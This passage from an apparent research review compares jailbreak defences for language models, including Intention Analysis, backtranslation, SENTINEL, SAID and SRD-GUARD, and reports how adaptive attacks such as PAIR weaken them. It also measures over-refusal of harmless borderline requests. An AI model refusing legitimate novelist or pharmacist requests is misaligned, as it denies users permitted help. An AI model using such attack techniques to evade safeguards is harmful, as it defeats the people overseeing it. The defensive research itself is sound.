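Recognising the intention doesn't seem to be enough to prevent harmful answers. Several models named the intention almost every time, yet the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.3% in Vicuna-7B to 19.3% in MPT-30B. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's underlying safety also matters. This is plausible, since a model that identifies a harmful intention may still comply with the request. However, the attack success rate without any defence is a poor predictor of how well the method works.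 On SAP200, ChatGLM-6B had the lowest undefended rate of the five weaker models, and the method reduced it from 45.8% to 6.1%. The method reduced DeepSeek-67B's rate from 82.4% to 1.6%.

The measure of recognition was also very generous. Zhang and colleagues counted an intention as recognised if the reply began with the required phrase, on the grounds that models that began this way generally analysed the request correctly. But in one published example, a role-play about forcing people out of their homes, ChatGLM-6B used the phrase and then described a request for guidance on keeping the residents safe. It misunderstood the request but still refused. Conversely, Llama-2 got a lower recognition score partly because it often refused immediately instead of using the phrase. MPT-30B may therefore have named the wrong intention before giving some of its harmful answers, in which case those answers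 aren't evidence that recognition fails to protect a model.

In a further test, one Vicuna model answered using an intention that the other had named. Switching between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions changed attack success by less than one percentage point. This suggests that naming these intentions doesn't require a larger model, though attack success was already so low that a larger model could have reduced it only slightly.

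The best evidence for recognition comes from Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*. They trained some models to name intentions, then gave those models' statements as extra context to models without this training, using attacks that had already succeeded against the latter. The statements made nearly all of these attacks fail on GPT-4.1-mini and substantially reduced their success on Llama-3.1-8B, but helped Qwen-2.5-7B much less. They also report that the intentions produced by ordinary Intention Analysis often missed the hidden harm. Evidently, an accurate statement can help a model that wasn't trained to use it.

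Still, Yeo and colleagues didn't include a placeholder or an irrelevant statement for comparison. They chose attacks that had worked on a particular prompt, so some might have failed after any change to that prompt.

### The safety wording

An experiment on models that answer questions about images comes closer to separating the effect of naming the intention from the effect of the safety wording. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an instruction much like the first stage of Intention Analysis, but without the reference to safety, ethics and legality. They tested it alone, a safety reminder alone, and the two together on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open model that is now old.

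Each cell of the table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused, followed by the percentage of harmless requests refused.

| Model and test set | Nothing added | Intention only | Reminder only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, MM-SafetyBench | 6 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 12 / 4 | 36 / 3 |
| 7B, MOSSBench | 14 / 3 | 20 / 1 | 32 / 4 | 51 / 14 |
| 13B, MM-SafetyBench | 10 / 3 | 11 / 4 | 18 / 4 | 27 / 4 |
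| 13B, MOSSBench | 30 / 4 | 26 / 3 | 47 / 8 | 49 / 10 |

Naming the intention without mentioning safety had very little effect, and on one test the larger model refused slightly fewer harmful requests. The reminder alone had a larger effect, but in all four rows, using both raised refusals of harmful requests by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the first row, naming added 1 point, the reminder added 6, and using both added 30. A reminder may be easier to apply once the model has written down what the user wants.

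The combination improved discrimination more on MM-SafetyBench than on MOSSBench. On MM-SafetyBench, d' rises from about 0.5 to 1.5 in the smaller model and from 0.6 to 1.1 in the larger one. On MOSSBench, it rises from 0.8 to 1.1 in the smaller model but hardly changes from 1.2 in the larger one, where the combination seems only to have shifted the threshold for refusing. MOSSBench is the harder test of over-refusal because its harmless requests are meant to look suspicious. These values are rough, since the models refused so few harmless requests. Naming alone gives the smaller model a d' of about 1.5 on MOSSBench, but much of that gain depends on the model refusing about two harmless requests instead of seven.

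Long and colleagues classify intention naming as improving discrimination and reminders as shifting the threshold. They base this mainly on a separate test in which the model said whether it would refuse each request. A defence's success rate in that test correlated only moderately (0.59) with its success rate when the model answered normally, so the refusals in the table are probably better evidence.

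The way refusals were counted may exaggerate the reminder's effect. The reminder told the model to answer "I am sorry" when it detected something harmful, and the counting program looked for that kind of phrase. A model without the reminder might refuse in other words, which the program could miss.

Zhang and colleagues also wrote two alternative pairs of instructions to show that their results didn't depend on particular wording. Attack success on SAP200 stayed between 0.9% and 5.8% in three models, which rules out a lucky choice of words. But the alternatives changed only the vocabulary and sentence structure of the same instructions, so the test doesn't measure how the method would perform without its safety wording.

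### One turn or two

Zhang and colleagues also wrote a version that takes only one turn. It tells the model to identify the intention, consider whether the request breaks any ethical, legal or safety guidelines, and then respond. The model doesn't have to explain the intention, so it may answer without writing it down. The table compares attack success on SAP200.

| Model | No defence | Safety reminder | One pass | Two stages |
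|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 45.8% | 3.13% | 39.0% | 6.12% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73.4% | 33.8% | 5.50% | 0.31% |
| Vicuna-13B | 65.4% | 36.9% | 1.13% | 1.12% |

For the Vicuna models, one pass worked almost as well as two stages and much better than the reminder, so they evidently did not need a separate turn. They may not have needed to write the intention down either. The improvement may have come from the instruction to check this particular request against the guidelines, which is a specific task, whereas the reminder is only general advice. People showed a similar pattern in the reflection experiments, where explaining an answer helped but a general appeal to reason did not.

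The results for ChatGLM-6B are harder to explain. One pass barely helped, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the model being less powerful. Perhaps it could not follow several instructions at once and did better when given them one at a time. But the plain reminder, which has neither a naming step nor a second turn, did better than both versions of Intention Analysis. The reminder's position might matter, since it was in the system prompt and the one-pass instruction was in the user's message. For this model and these attacks, there is no sign that naming the intention added anything beyond what a reminder could do.

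### Distance from the original prompt

Zhang and colleagues' own explanation is closest to the third. They measured attention, which roughly indicates how much each part of the text contributes to the model's answer. In Vicuna-13B, the framed part of the prompt received much less attention during both stages of Intention Analysis than it did with no defence, and this was true in every layer. They conclude that the method works by suppressing the model's tendency to follow the jailbreak.

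That may be right, but the parts of a prompt compete for a limited amount of attention, so adding almost any text would tend to leave less for the rest. A comparison with filler of the same length would make the measurement more informative. Attention could also fall because the model has recognised the request, since a model that is going to refuse has less use for the details of a role-play.

The placeholder test fits the distance explanation fairly well, since a meaningless statement still gave considerable protection. But the second instruction, which the model read after that statement and just before answering, told it to obey its safety rules. A cleaner test would give the model an irrelevant first task, such as counting the words in the message, and leave safety out of both turns. If attack success still fell sharply, distance would be a good explanation. Neither Zhang and colleagues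 nor Long and colleagues ran this test.

The safety wording probably accounts for much of the effect, and naming the intention seems to make that wording more effective in some models.

### Costs for harmless requests

Zhang and colleagues tested general helpfulness with AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary requests. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model won. With Intention Analysis, the three models with the highest initial win rates dropped the most. Llama-3-8B fell from 78.8% to 69.6%, DeepSeek-67B from 86.4% to 78.6%, and GPT-3.5 from 80.3% to 76.6%. Changes in the other five models ranged from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 2.1.

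Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.6 to 1.5 points in the seven models tested. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose in all five models that took it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves general helpfulness. That seems fair for some of the models, but a loss of 9 points is substantial when most users make no harmful requests. The second turn also increased the average time per answer on SAP200 from 13.2 to 19.5 seconds across ChatGLM-6B and the two Vicuna models.

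None of these tests measures how often models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary questions are a poor substitute. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows this with the safety reminder in diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right. With the reminder, the models refused fewer than 1% of standard science, mathematics and programming questions, but refusals rose by 8.34 percentage points on the harmless requests in XSTest that sound dangerous.

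Yeo and colleagues later tested Intention Analysis in this way on 250 harmless requests from XSTest. Models refused more of the requests when using it, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to its repeated safety reminders. One request asked how to "smash" an exam, meaning do very well in it, and some of the defences they compared led the model to refuse the request or treat it as possible cheating. The instruction to look for a harmful intention may itself have framed the request as harmful.

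They also found that both methods can lower accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, Intention Analysis lowered scores by 4.1 points on school science questions, 6.0 on mathematics problems and 3.1 on graduate-level science, while the reminder lowered them by 0.8, 1.8 and 2.2 points. In GPT-4.1-mini, Intention Analysis caused almost no loss, but the reminder lowered accuracy on graduate-level science by 34.1 points, so a short reminder is evidently not always the safer choice for ordinary work.

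### Tests on newer models

Intention Analysis looked much less effective when Yeo and colleagues tested it against a more persistent attacker. They applied several attacks to 100 harmful requests, including a fixed fictional frame and an automated method called PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request. GPT-4.1 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack. The table gives attack success rates. Llama and Qwen used the two-stage version of Intention Analysis, and GPT-4.1-mini used the one-pass version.

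| Attack | Model | No defence | Safety reminder | Intention Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fictional frame | Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 0% |
| Fixed fictional frame | Qwen-2.5-7B | 63% | 11% | 0% |
| Fixed fictional frame | GPT-4.1-mini | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 48% | 32% |
| PAIR | Qwen-2.5-7B | 99% | 97% | 89% |
| PAIR | GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 74% | 60% |

Intention Analysis blocked every attack that used the fixed frame, but the reminder blocked nearly all of them too. Against PAIR, Intention Analysis did better than the reminder on all three models, though most attacks on Qwen and GPT-4.1-mini still succeeded. PAIR makes many attempts at each request and needs only one to work, so its success rates aren't comparable with the original ones, where each prompt had a single try. The PAIR rates are arguably closer to what a determined user could achieve.

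*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports another test of Intention Analysis on two models from 2024, run as a comparison for SENTINEL, the paper's own method of extracting intentions. The test used 300 cases for each attack, and a model trained to detect harmful answers scored the answers. The table shows attack success with each version of Intention Analysis.

| Attack method | Llama-3.1-8B, one pass | Llama-3.1-8B, two stages | Qwen-2.5-14B, one pass | Qwen-2.5-14B, two stages |
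|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.67% | 1.00% | 7.33% | 2.67% |
| FewShot | 3.67% | 1.00% | 7.67% | 2.00% |
| PAIR | 19.67% | 5.00% | 20.33% | 9.67% |
| AutoDAN | 18.33% | 9.33% | 21.67% | 12.00% |
| GPTFuzz | 15.33% | 8.67% | 24.33% | 13.00% |
| RADICAL | 12.67% | 10.33% | 18.00% | 13.33% |

Two stages did better than one in every comparison. On average, they reduced attack success from 12.4% to 5.9% for Llama and from 16.6% to 8.8% for Qwen. The protection was strongest against FewShot and GCG, which adds near-gibberish found by computer search. It was weaker against AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and RADICAL, which surround the request with much more text.

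The comparison doesn't include the same two models without a defence, so it can't show how much Intention Analysis helped. Chen and colleagues tested the closely related Llama-3-8B without a defence, and AutoDAN succeeded against it only 3.67% of the time, compared with 9.33% against Llama-3.1-8B with the two-stage defence. The two Llama models may differ in how vulnerable they are, so 9.33% could be a large improvement or none at all. Chen and colleagues say the results are weaker because the framed prompt can also influence the naming step.

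## Having a second model restate the request

With Intention Analysis, the model states the user's intention in the same conversation as the framed prompt, so the framing can influence that step too. Having a second model restate the request in a separate conversation might avoid this. If a user tells the first model to answer as a retired burglar, the second model is asked only to summarise that message, not to play the burglar. The second model can be a copy of the first, since the protection is supposed to come from the different task rather than from greater ability.

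But a second model that reads the prompt is still reading text the attacker wrote. Researchers have therefore also tried having it restate the request from the draft answer, or from what the prompt and the answer have in common. Some use the restatement only as a check, without replacing the prompt or adding to it. The system refuses if the restatement looks harmful, and otherwise answers the original prompt in full.

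### Guessing the request from the answer

In the simplest approach, paraphrasing, a second model rewrites the prompt and the answering model receives only the new wording. This should work well against attacks that depend on exact characters, such as strings of near-gibberish. It is less promising against role-play, because "answer as a retired burglar" may become "respond as a former housebreaker".

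Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, compared paraphrasing with a method that never shows the second model the prompt. Backtranslation works as follows:

1. The target model answers the prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal.
2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses what request produced it. If several requests are possible, it must give the most harmful one.
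3. A filter tests whether the guess fits the answer. If not, the user gets the original answer.
4. The target model responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets the standard refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer from step 1.

An attacker controls the prompt but has only indirect control over the answer. If the attack works, the answer contains the harmful material but probably less of the framing. In one published example, the attack presented a theft as part of a role-play. A paraphrase of the prompt kept the role-play in more formal language, and GPT-3.5 complied. The request guessed from the answer was just to steal from a high-value target, and GPT-3.5 refused it.

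The filter in step 3 is there because the second model sometimes guesses badly. It measures how probable the target model finds its own answer, given the guessed request:

l = (1/N) Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁)

Here S′ is the guess, Oᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, and the sum covers the first N tokens. If the answer is a pancake recipe and the guess is about explosives, l will be very low. Wang and colleagues ignored guesses with l below −2, where the tokens had a typical probability of less than about 14%.

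With no defence, Vicuna-13B's answers to 80 ordinary prompts averaged 6.80 out of 10 for quality. Backtranslation lowered the average to 6.11 without the filter and 6.34 with it, and resisted 94% of one set of attacks in both cases. A stricter threshold of −1 raised the average to 6.40 but reduced resistance to 90%.

The filter can only catch guesses that don't match the answer. Instructions for opening a locked door fit "How do I get into my own house?" and "How do I break into a house?" about equally well, and the second model has been told to prefer the more harmful guess. Backtranslation may therefore be biased toward refusing too much. Wang and colleagues did not test this on harmless requests that sound dangerous, so their results can't show whether the method is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more readily.

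### Results from 2024

Early results were impressive, though the models tested are now several generations old. Against persuasive prompts, which argue that the model should comply, GPT-3.5 resisted 8% of attacks with no defence, 38% with paraphrasing and 70% with backtranslation. On Vicuna-13B, paraphrasing raised resistance to near-gibberish attacks from 8% to 84%, but to AutoDAN, which produces long readable prompts, only from 4% to 30%. Backtranslation raised resistance to the same two attacks to 98% and 96% respectively.

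Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to rate the harmfulness of its own answers and refuse to give any it rated as harmful. This blocked only 30% of the persuasive prompts, so reading the answer doesn't fully explain why backtranslation works. It seems to help that the model gets a plain request, which it can already refuse, instead of having to judge an answer.

Backtranslation can be only as reliable as the target model's refusals of plainly stated harmful requests. If the model doesn't refuse those, removing the manipulative framing won't protect it.

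### Attacks tuned to the defence

In most of these tests, the attacker had prepared the prompts against an undefended model ("fixed" in the table). Wang and colleagues also let PAIR adjust its prompts against the whole defended system ("tuned"). The table shows the percentage of attacks resisted, which is 100 minus the attack success rate.

| Model | No defence | Paraphrasing, fixed | Paraphrasing, tuned | Backtranslation, fixed | Backtranslation, tuned |
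|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 78% | 64% | 88% | 76% |
| Llama-2-13B | 64% | 90% | 54% | 98% | 94% |
| Vicuna-13B | 8% | 80% | 4% | 94% | 56% |

On Vicuna, tuning made paraphrasing useless and removed much of the benefit of backtranslation. On GPT-3.5 the rates fell less, by 14 points for paraphrasing and 12 for backtranslation. On Llama-2 the rate for paraphrasing fell by 36 points, to below the rate with no defense, while the rate for backtranslation fell by only 4.

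Each figure comes from 50 requests, so the difference between 4% and 8% is only two requests, which is not good evidence that paraphrasing makes a model more vulnerable. The scoring was also generous to the defences, because GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10 for harm and an attack counted as resisted unless the answer scored a 10. Still, backtranslation clearly held up better on all three models. Its weakest result was on Vicuna, which had little safety training and so was presumably the least reliable at refusing the guessed request.

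Later adaptive tests, including one by Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, suggest that a defence's results against fixed prompts can greatly overstate its protection against someone who keeps revising their prompts.

### Matching the prompt with the answer

Chen and colleagues designed SENTINEL to use both the prompt and the answer. They reason that a successful jailbreak has to produce an answer about what the attacker wants, so if a prompt surrounds a harmful question with a long story, the answer should match the question more closely than the story.

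SENTINEL doesn't use a second model or write a restatement in sentences. It divides the prompt and the answer into short overlapping passages, represents each passage by the target model's internal activity, and gives the passages weights that minimise

pᵀD₁₂q − α(pᵀD₁₁p + qᵀD₂₂q)

The weights on the prompt's passages are p, and those on the answer's passages are q. D₁₂ contains the distances in meaning between prompt passages and answer passages, so the first term is small when the heavily weighted passages of each are about the same thing. D₁₁ and D₂₂ contain the distances between passages within the prompt and within the answer. Subtracting their terms stops the method from putting all the weight on a single passage, and α sets how strongly they count.

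The highly weighted words form an extract, which serves as the restatement. SENTINEL then measures how strongly the extract activates a "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. It repeats the check while the model writes and stops the answer if the score is too high.

The table shows rates before and after adding SENTINEL. The attack success rate is averaged from the separate results for seven kinds of attack. The borderline requests are harmless questions from OR-Bench that sound as though they might be harmful.

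| Model | Attack success | Ordinary requests refused | Borderline requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.4% → 2.4% | 0.9% → 3.1% | 15.8% → 34.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.4% → 1.9% | 0.8% → 3.1% | 7.4% → 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.5% → 2.9% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 1.7% → 24.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 54.4% → 4.4% | 0.5% → 2.1% | 5.3% → 20.8% |

No single attack succeeded against SENTINEL more than 7.4% of the time. Over-refusal seems minor on ordinary requests, but SENTINEL made the models refuse between a fifth and a third of borderline ones. If we count every failed attack as a refusal, d′ on the borderline requests rises from about 1.5 to 2.5 in Vicuna but only from 2.3 to 2.6 in Llama-3. SENTINEL therefore seems to improve discrimination and also greatly lower the threshold for refusal, with the lower threshold accounting for most of the effect in Llama-3. However, several competing defences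 gave similar protection while refusing many more borderline requests.

Chen and colleagues also ran a control that the Intention Analysis experiments lacked. When they weighted the words at random, the extracts often made jailbreaks look harmless. When they scored the whole text instead of an extract, the jailbreaks overlapped with innocent prompts. Finding the right part of the text evidently matters, which is good evidence that removing the frame can help a model recognise a request.

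SENTINEL was also tested against an attacker with full access to the target model. Attack success on Vicuna-7B stayed between 3.0% and 6.7%, because the attacks that hid the request from SENTINEL tended to produce useless answers. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one model, and the people who built the defence also designed the attacks.

### Separate intent analysers

Other researchers have told the second model to look for the prompt's purpose instead of rewording the text. *SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fresh call to the target model to reduce the prompt to one or more short statements of intent, ignoring stories and roles. The instruction doesn't mention safety. The target model then responds to each statement after a short opening chosen because it prompts refusals of harmful requests. If the model refuses any of the statements, the system refuses the original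 prompt. Otherwise, it answers the original in full.

SAID and paraphrasing differed most on attacks that hide a request in nested fiction. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), Vicuna-7B's answers averaged 3.68 with no defence, 3.88 with paraphrasing and 1.00 with SAID. For Guanaco, another open model, the averages were 4.54, 4.04 and 1.94. When Chen and colleagues added the parts of SAID to Guanaco one at a time, stating the intent was not enough by itself, and nested fiction remained difficult until they also processed long prompts in pieces and added the chosen opening.

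SAID harmed ordinary answers less than Intention Analysis did. On Llama-2-7B, answers averaged 4.06 out of 5 for helpfulness and related qualities with no defence, 4.00 with SAID and 2.41 with Intention Analysis. But the study tested for refusals of harmless requests using everyday instructions, so it gives little idea of how SAID treats a crime novelist's requests.

*IntentionReasoner* (2025) trains a guard model specifically for this task, rewarding it for making rewritten requests safe while keeping them useful and short. A version with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 2.6% attack success and 1.8% over-refusal across six benchmarks. These figures are much better than those of most instructed models, which suggests that judging intent doesn't require a large model.

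A general-purpose model that only analyses the request may do much worse. Zhao and colleagues placed a separate intent analyser in front of GPT-4.1-mini. It read the whole conversation and blocked the request if it judged the user's intent malicious. Two strong automated attacks succeeded 77% to 98% of the time without the analyser and 48% to 78% of the time with it. The analyser has to decide before the model answers, when a well-framed request may still look innocent.

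### Restating several times

*SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a separate restatement can help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In this system, a second model writes five direct versions of the prompt, leaving out role-plays, stories and stated motives when they don't seem essential. Four small models then score the original and each rewrite for risk from 0 to 10, and the system averages their scores.

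If any version scores 6 or more, the system blocks the request. If all of them score below 3, it sends the original to the target model. For requests in between, it compares the average risk of the rewrites with the risk of the original. If the rewrites score higher, which suggests that the context was hiding some of the risk, the system sends the riskiest rewrite with a warning. Otherwise, it sends the original with a warning.

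The target models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a version of Llama-3-8B without the usual safety training. The table shows the results when Wang and colleagues removed the rewriting step but kept the scoring. The "attacks resisted" figures are averages over three kinds of attack.

| Model | Rewriting | Attacks resisted | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, uncensored | Yes | 91.4% | 8.0% |
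| Llama-3-8B, uncensored | No | 50.7% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Yes | 100% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 64.5% | 16.5% |

Rewriting stopped many more attacks without increasing over-refusal, so a greater general tendency to refuse can't explain the improvement. The harmless requests came from the hardest part of OR-Bench, where the refusal rates with Intention Analysis were 46% and 38%.

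These figures may be optimistic, though. On one attack, adding a fifth scoring model lowered resistance from 85% to 66% and raised over-refusal from 8% to 32%. Using seven rewrites instead of five also made both results slightly worse. There is no obvious reason why four scorers and five rewrites should be best, so these settings may have done well partly because they happened to suit the test requests.

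### Teams of agents

AutoDefense, a system from 2024, uses several models rather than one, and they read only the answer. One analyses the answer's intention, another infers the original request, and a third decides whether to block the answer. Its developers reported that one version cut attack success on GPT-3.5 from 55.7% to 8.0%.

In *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wit and Pang (2025) compared how one, two, and three agents judged answers that GPT-3.5 gave to three jailbreaks. The single agent judged the answer directly. In the team of two, one agent inferred the intention and the request before the other judged. In the team of three, separate agents inferred the intention and the request. Each cell below gives the share of harmless answers that the team wrongly blocked, then the share of harmful answers that it let through.

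| Attack | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterDan | 73% / 4% | 9% / 25% | 1% / 27% |
| JB | 63% / 3% | 23% / 38% | 11% / 65% |
| AutoDefense's original attack | 14% / 3% | 4% / 19% | 1% / 22% |

Larger teams blocked less of everything, so the extra steps made the system more lenient. We have usually seen the threshold shift the other way. The effect on discrimination (d′) depended on the attack. From one agent to three, d′ rose from 1.1 to 2.9 on BetterDan, fell from 1.6 to 0.9 on JB and hardly changed on the original attack.

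The agents' explanations suggest one reason for the leniency. When an answer gave facts about malware or about evading surveillance, the agents often decided that its purpose was educational. An answer doesn't show why the user wanted it, and these agents tended to assume a harmless reason. Backtranslation avoids this by asking for the most harmful possibility, but it risks guessing too harshly. Wit and Pang also suggest that dividing the task can make agents fail to consider the answer as a whole. Many JB answers contained both a refusal and harmful material, and the refusal seems to have made the agents more lenient.

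Not all of the false blocks were over-refusals. The researchers counted an answer as harmless whenever the jailbreak had failed, so some of the blocked answers were already refusals, and blocking those harms nobody. The labels treated as correct came from GPT-4.1, and Wit and Pang disagreed with several of them.

### When the context is genuine

All of these methods depend on a request's context being less important than its core. For many honest users, though, the context is what makes the request reasonable. Suppose a novelist asks for a scene in which a detective works out how a guest was poisoned. A second model might restate this as "Explain how to poison someone", and a safety-trained model would refuse. The same could happen to a hospital pharmacist who asks which drug combinations are fatal, or to a researcher who wants examples of phishing emails to train a filter. Wang and colleagues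 acknowledge that no clear linguistic boundary separates legitimate context from disguise, because the same words can serve as either.

The damage depends partly on how the system uses the restatement. If a paraphrase replaces the novelist's prompt, losing the detective ruins the scene even when the model answers. SAID and backtranslation answer the original prompt once it passes the check, so the novelist gets either the whole scene or a refusal. With SRD-GUARD, when a request falls in its middle range and looks riskier after rewriting, the model answers the most suspicious version. Wang and colleagues counted refusals of harmless requests but did not test whether answers to the rewritten requests still met the user's needs.

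Guessing the request from the answer should be less likely to penalize legitimate fiction than working from the prompt. If the answer is a real scene, with characters and very little chemistry, the second model will probably guess that someone asked for a scene. It will probably still recognize a request for a recipe if the answer is a recipe with a character's name added. The fictional frame then matters only as far as it shaped the answer, which seems about right. But the instruction to choose the most harmful guess could undo this advantage, and a judge may object to the fiction anyway. In Wit and Pang's study, the one-agent and two-agent systems both blocked an answer whose examples of violent content were a horror-film chase, a stunt gone wrong and a superhero fight.

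Professional claims are harder to handle. A second model might restate a pharmacist's question about drug interactions and a stranger's as the same paragraph, and a model that sees only that paragraph can't tell whether a pharmacist asked.

The published over-refusal rates don't show how often any of this happens. SENTINEL's harmless questions did not use the role-plays and stories that surrounded its attacks, so they don't test honest uses of those frames. OR-Bench includes requests that combine a sensitive subject with a legitimate purpose, which makes SRD-GUARD's 8% and 12% more informative. A better test would be to restate requests from working novelists, pharmacists and security researchers, then ask those people whether the answers were still useful.

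## Models trained to reason before they answer

A developer who relies on prompting has to add the restatement instruction to every conversation, and the model may still misjudge what the user wants. Developers can instead train the model on examples that put a statement of the user's intention, or a longer passage of reasoning, before each answer, so that it writes one without being told to. Many current models already reason at length before they answer, so the usefulness of this step matters well beyond jailbreak defences.

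### Learning to write the intention first

Yeo and colleagues developed a version of this called Intent-FT, where FT stands for fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model. They made the training examples as follows:

1. They took 100 jailbreak prompts, each with the plain harmful request it was hiding.
2. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, read both and explained how to get from the jailbreak to the plain request.
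3. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a safe answer to follow the explanation.
4. The model in training saw only the jailbreak and learned to produce the explanation and the safe answer.

DeepSeek-V3 could see the plain request behind each jailbreak, so it didn't have to guess the hidden intention. The smaller model then learned to infer the intention without that help. Yeo and colleagues also added about 500 harmless requests with stated intentions, so that the model would write an intention every time. The statements don't label requests as harmful or harmless, because a model that wrongly wrote "harmful" would probably then refuse. When someone uses the trained model, the system adds the marker that opens the intention statement, so the model has to begin by stating the intention.

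The table shows attack success rates for two automated methods that repeatedly revise a prompt. "Ordinary safety training" means fine-tuning on plainly worded harmful requests paired with safe answers.

| Attack | Model | No defence | Intention Analysis | Ordinary safety training | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 32% | 98% | 19% |
| PAIR | Qwen-2.5-7B | 99% | 89% | 100% | 22% |
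| PAIR | GPT-4.1-mini | 98% | 60% | 96% | 40% |
| Adaptive Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 17% | 92% | 7% |
| Adaptive Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | 99% | 92% | 94% | 49% |
| Adaptive Attack | GPT-4.1-mini | 63% | 48% | 48% | 0% |

Intent-FT did best in every row, and a general tendency to refuse doesn't seem to explain why. On the harmless but alarming requests in XSTest, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused less often after the training than before. General ability changed little in most cases. Across three tests of science and mathematics, Qwen's accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 1.9 percentage points, and GPT-4.1-mini's changed by at most 1.3 points. Llama lost between 1.6 and 4.8 points.

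It's less clear that writing the intention is what protects the model. Ordinary safety training lacked both the stated intentions and the jailbreaks, so either could account for the difference. Yeo and colleagues didn't train a model on the same 100 jailbreaks with safe answers and no stated intentions. They trained one on the harmless examples alone, and it remained easy to attack even though it had learned to state an intention first. Stating an intention is therefore not enough without examples of recognizing the request behind a manipulative framing, although about 60 such examples gave robust protection. XSTest uses prompts with alarming words, so it can't show how Intent-FT treats an honest novelist's role-play.

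### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to consider how the rules apply to a request, as well as what the user wants. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the basic procedure. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers then train a model to produce that reasoning and answer from the request alone. In OpenAI's version, the same model can write the examples and be trained on them, while other versions use a stronger model to teach a weaker one.

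*STAR-1* (2025) applies the idea with only 1,000 training examples. Its policies cover eight categories of harm and draw on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. All such training is meant to teach a model to use its reasoning to recognize harmful requests in innocent settings and harmless requests that sound alarming.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether reasoning improves safety in four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). They used 2,500 harmful requests, mostly jailbreaks, and 2,885 harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. Four classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

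Ri and colleagues first tested whether they could predict from the model's internal state if it would end up refusing. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers for the first token of the reasoning, then tested it on requests that weren't in its training data.

When compared on one request the model refused and one it answered, the probe scored the refused request higher 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the set of requests. Guessing would get 50%. The prediction worked within the harmful requests and within the harmless ones, so the probe wasn't just separating harmful requests from harmless ones. A similar classifier that used only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the user's message and rose sharply at the end, just before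 the model began to reason.

This doesn't show that the reasoning is useless, because an outcome can be predictable and still depend on the reasoning. Some requests are also so clear that the outcome should be predictable, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore tested the effect of the reasoning more directly.

### Answering from partial reasoning

For each request, Ri and colleagues generated eight separate passages of reasoning and cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its length, or left it whole. They then sampled eight final answers from each partial passage. If q is the share of those eight answers that were refusals, the measure of disagreement is

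continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

The score is 0 when all the answers from a passage have the same outcome and 1 when they split evenly. After only 20% of the reasoning, its average was below 0.2 in all four models. The average would be 0.2 if every partial passage led to its usual outcome about 95% of the time.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the rest of the reasoning mostly follows the direction set by the first part. The measure alone can't quite establish that, because eight answers given after 20% of the reasoning could all agree with one another and still differ from the answer that the full reasoning would produce.

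Ri and colleagues also tested changes of direction within the reasoning. For 500 requests, three frontier models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the passages swung at least once between refusal and compliance. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. In 71% to 92% of swings, the refusal rate did not change statistically significantly. For example, the model might write that a request looks dangerous after all, yet answer it as often as before. About three quarters of the swings happened when at least 95% of the sampled answers already had the same outcome.

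### More compliance or more refusal

The simplest test compares answers with and without reasoning. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each request in each condition and recorded whether most were refusals. The majority outcome was the same in both conditions for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the set of requests.

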